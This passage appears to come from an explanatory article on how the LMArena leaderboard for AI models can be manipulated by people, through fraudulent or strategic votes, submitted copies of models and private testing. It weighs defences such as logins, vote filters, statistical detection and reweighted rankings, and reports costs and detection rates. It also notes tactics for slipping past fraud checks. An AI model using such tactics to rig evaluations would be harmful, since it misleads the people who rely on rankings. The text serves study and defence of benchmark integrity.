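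Singh and colleagues also trained a model on different amounts of Arena data. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human votes. The experiment suggests that Arena data helps a model with the kind of prompts Arena's users write, but it doesn't measure how far the model would rise in the ranking.

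Arena has adopted some of the recommendations. It now keeps a public list of the models it has retired, after Singh and colleagues found that it had quietly removed 205 of 243 models. A company that gives Arena early access to a model must confirm in writing that it will release that same model. But companies may still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to set a fixed limit, such as three versions at a time, and to publish every score permanently.

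### Defences and their cost to honest voters

A site can deter fraudulent voters by making each vote more expensive. Huang and colleagues estimated that manipulating an undefended leaderboard would cost about $440, almost all of it for preparation. If the site required a login and allowed 100 conversations per account, the 18,000 conversations needed to move a model up one place would take 180 accounts. Most honest users already have an email address or social media profile to log in with, but some may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. One possible limit that Huang and colleagues suggest, the median number of conversations per user, would also by definition be too low for about half of honest users.

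Another option is to ignore or discount votes on prompts that someone has already used. Huang and colleagues estimated that this would add $2.20 to the attacker's cost per conversation, or about $40,000 to raise Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to fourth and $450,000 to raise it to first. The estimate assumes that the attacker has to prepare separately for each new prompt. Min and colleagues found that their attack still worked on new prompts without further preparation, so the real cost could be far lower. The rule would also discount votes from honest people who ask common questions.

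A site can also look for suspicious voters. Huang and colleagues proposed a statistical test that compares each user's votes with those of ordinary users, and set it to flag 1% of honest users by mistake. It caught attackers who voted at random whenever the target model was absent, but not those who voted according to the public ranking. Publishing a slightly scrambled ranking exposed these attackers too, because they copied its mistakes. More scrambling caught more of them but gave readers a less accurate ranking.

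Min and colleagues tested a simpler check, which ignored a user's next 200 votes after a long run of identical choices. Even when it took 100 identical choices to trigger, the check removed 80% of the gain from one basic strategy. An attacker can avoid this check by varying her votes. Making about a fifth of her votes look normal also cut the statistical test's detection rate to 20%, and reduced her gain by less than 15%.

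Another defense tested was to discard individual votes that contradict the models' past results. The strictest version ignored any vote for a model whose opponent had more than a 70% chance of winning, but the better attacks still moved a model up six or seven places. If one model normally beats another 75% of the time, this filter would discard the 25% of honest votes that go to the weaker model. It would also make it harder for a weak model that had improved to rise in the ranking.

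Entering extra models requires a different defence, since the votes are sincere. Fleisig and colleagues changed the Bradley–Terry calculation to give more weight to wins by strong models, following a variant of the Borda count in which first place earns one point, second place a half and third place a third. They tested the change at several strengths. The last column uses their measure of agreement with the original ranking to estimate how many of the 1,485 possible pairs of models swap order when nobody is cheating:

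| Strength of the change | Average rise from extra models | Largest rise | Pairs that swap order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 places | 15 places | 0 |
| 25% | 2.74 places | 14 places | about 5 |
| 50% | 2.63 places | 10 places | about 19 |
| 75% | 2.81 places | 8 places | about 40 |
| 100% | 4.39 places | 12 places | about 110 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer the 75% setting, which nearly halves the largest rise but slightly increases the average rise. At 50%, both fall, and the ranking stays closer to what honest voters chose. They did not test whether the change also protects against strategic voting.

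Hays and colleagues propose asking each company to rank its own models. If the votes put some of those models in a different order, the affected models all get the lowest score among them, so a copy that scores well by luck brings no benefit. They prove that the most a company can gain by submitting copies shrinks in proportion to 1/√s, where s is the number of votes per pair of models. In simulations, the method also made the overall ranking more accurate, even when companies made some mistakes about their own models. An honest company would still be penalised for mistakenly ranking a better model below a worse one.

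To counter strategic prompting, Fleisig and colleagues suggest sorting prompts into groups and giving each group equal weight, but they did not measure the effect. Equal weights could create a new weakness in small groups. If prompts were grouped by language, twenty votes in Scots would count as much as thousands in English, and an attacker could outnumber those twenty in an afternoon.

### Fraud checks on the live site

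Arena already had some of these defences when the studies appeared. Huang and colleagues, who worked with its developers, list bot protection, limits on activity and detection of malicious users, and say a login and more bot checks were planned. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added a filter in September 2025 that removes votes from users with statistically unusual patterns, in order to catch people who vote arbitrarily. The filter may miss strategic voters, because they have a consistent aim and can vote sincerely much of the time.

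None of the simulated votes had to pass the live site's checks. The simulations therefore estimate how many dishonest votes must enter the calculation, not how many an attacker must cast. If the checks remove a share c of her votes, then

votes cast = votes needed / (1 − c)

An attacker who needs 2,000 votes to count must cast 4,000 if the checks catch half of them, and 200,000 if they catch 99%. Researchers can't estimate c, the share of fraudulent votes caught, from stored votes, because these don't record which fraudulent votes the site blocked or missed. Researchers also can't tell from stored votes whether a sudden burst of activity would have led Arena's staff to investigate.

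In January 2025, Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking, though it could have missed some. Fleisig and colleagues did not try to manipulate the live ranking, for ethical reasons, but they call for tests on it. Arena could run such a test without harming anyone by hiring people to cast dishonest votes, recording those votes and deleting them before it calculates the scores.
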